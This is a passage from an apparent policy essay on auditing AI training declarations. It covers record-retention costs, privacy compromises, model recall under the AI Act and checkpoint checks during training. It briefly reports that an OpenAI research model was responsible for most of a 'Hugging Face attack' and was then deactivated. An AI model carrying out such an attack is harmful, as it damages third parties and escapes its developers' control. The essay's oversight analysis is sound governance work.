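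Storage costs are small for inference. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the text of requests for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. Their figures, which assume that a two-terabyte drive costs $90 and lasts a year, imply that keeping the text for a year would add about 0.2%, and keeping it for five years about 1%. At the same price, the drives to store 1,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters would cost about $36,000 a year, and those for 100,000 copies about $3.6 million. Backups and the optimiser's state would cost extra.

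Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Some customers pay for a service on the condition that the provider doesn't keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the conflict:

- Large customers could keep their own records and submit them to an audit when asked.
- The provider could keep data for only a few days if nothing looked wrong.
- The auditor could choose from a list of fingerprints without seeing the data, and the provider would keep only the chosen records.

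The last option works well for a routine audit but leaves little evidence for a later investigation. If three records fail, the auditor can't examine the others from that day, because the provider has deleted them. A sensible compromise would require the provider to keep all records that don't raise privacy problems until the declaration is final, and forbid it from deleting any related record once a check has failed. California already requires developers to keep some information for five years, but only what they redact from published safety documents.

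### A trained model already exists

A rollup can hold back a withdrawal until the challenge window closes, but by the time an auditor examines a training declaration, the developer already has the model. The developer may have used it for months to write code, generate training data or run experiments, and would keep those results even if it were fined later.

A regulator can still limit further gains. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a similar step when it deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the attack, and said its own researchers could no longer use it. But the investigators couldn't query the model either, so a regulator that ordered such a step would need to keep access for its auditors.

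Recall works poorly if the developer has released the model's parameters, because anyone may have downloaded a copy. It also works poorly if the model's outputs have already gone into other models. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's research model would eventually have contributed to its products in this way.

The regulator would do better to act before training ends. A developer could declare a large run when it reserves the chips, then commit to checkpoints and undergo random checks throughout training. An auditor who found a false segment could have the run stopped before the developer used the rest of the compute. If disputes remained after training, the regulator could delay the model's release until they were resolved. The developer would also have to keep the model out of its own research during the delay, and an auditor would have to check that it did.
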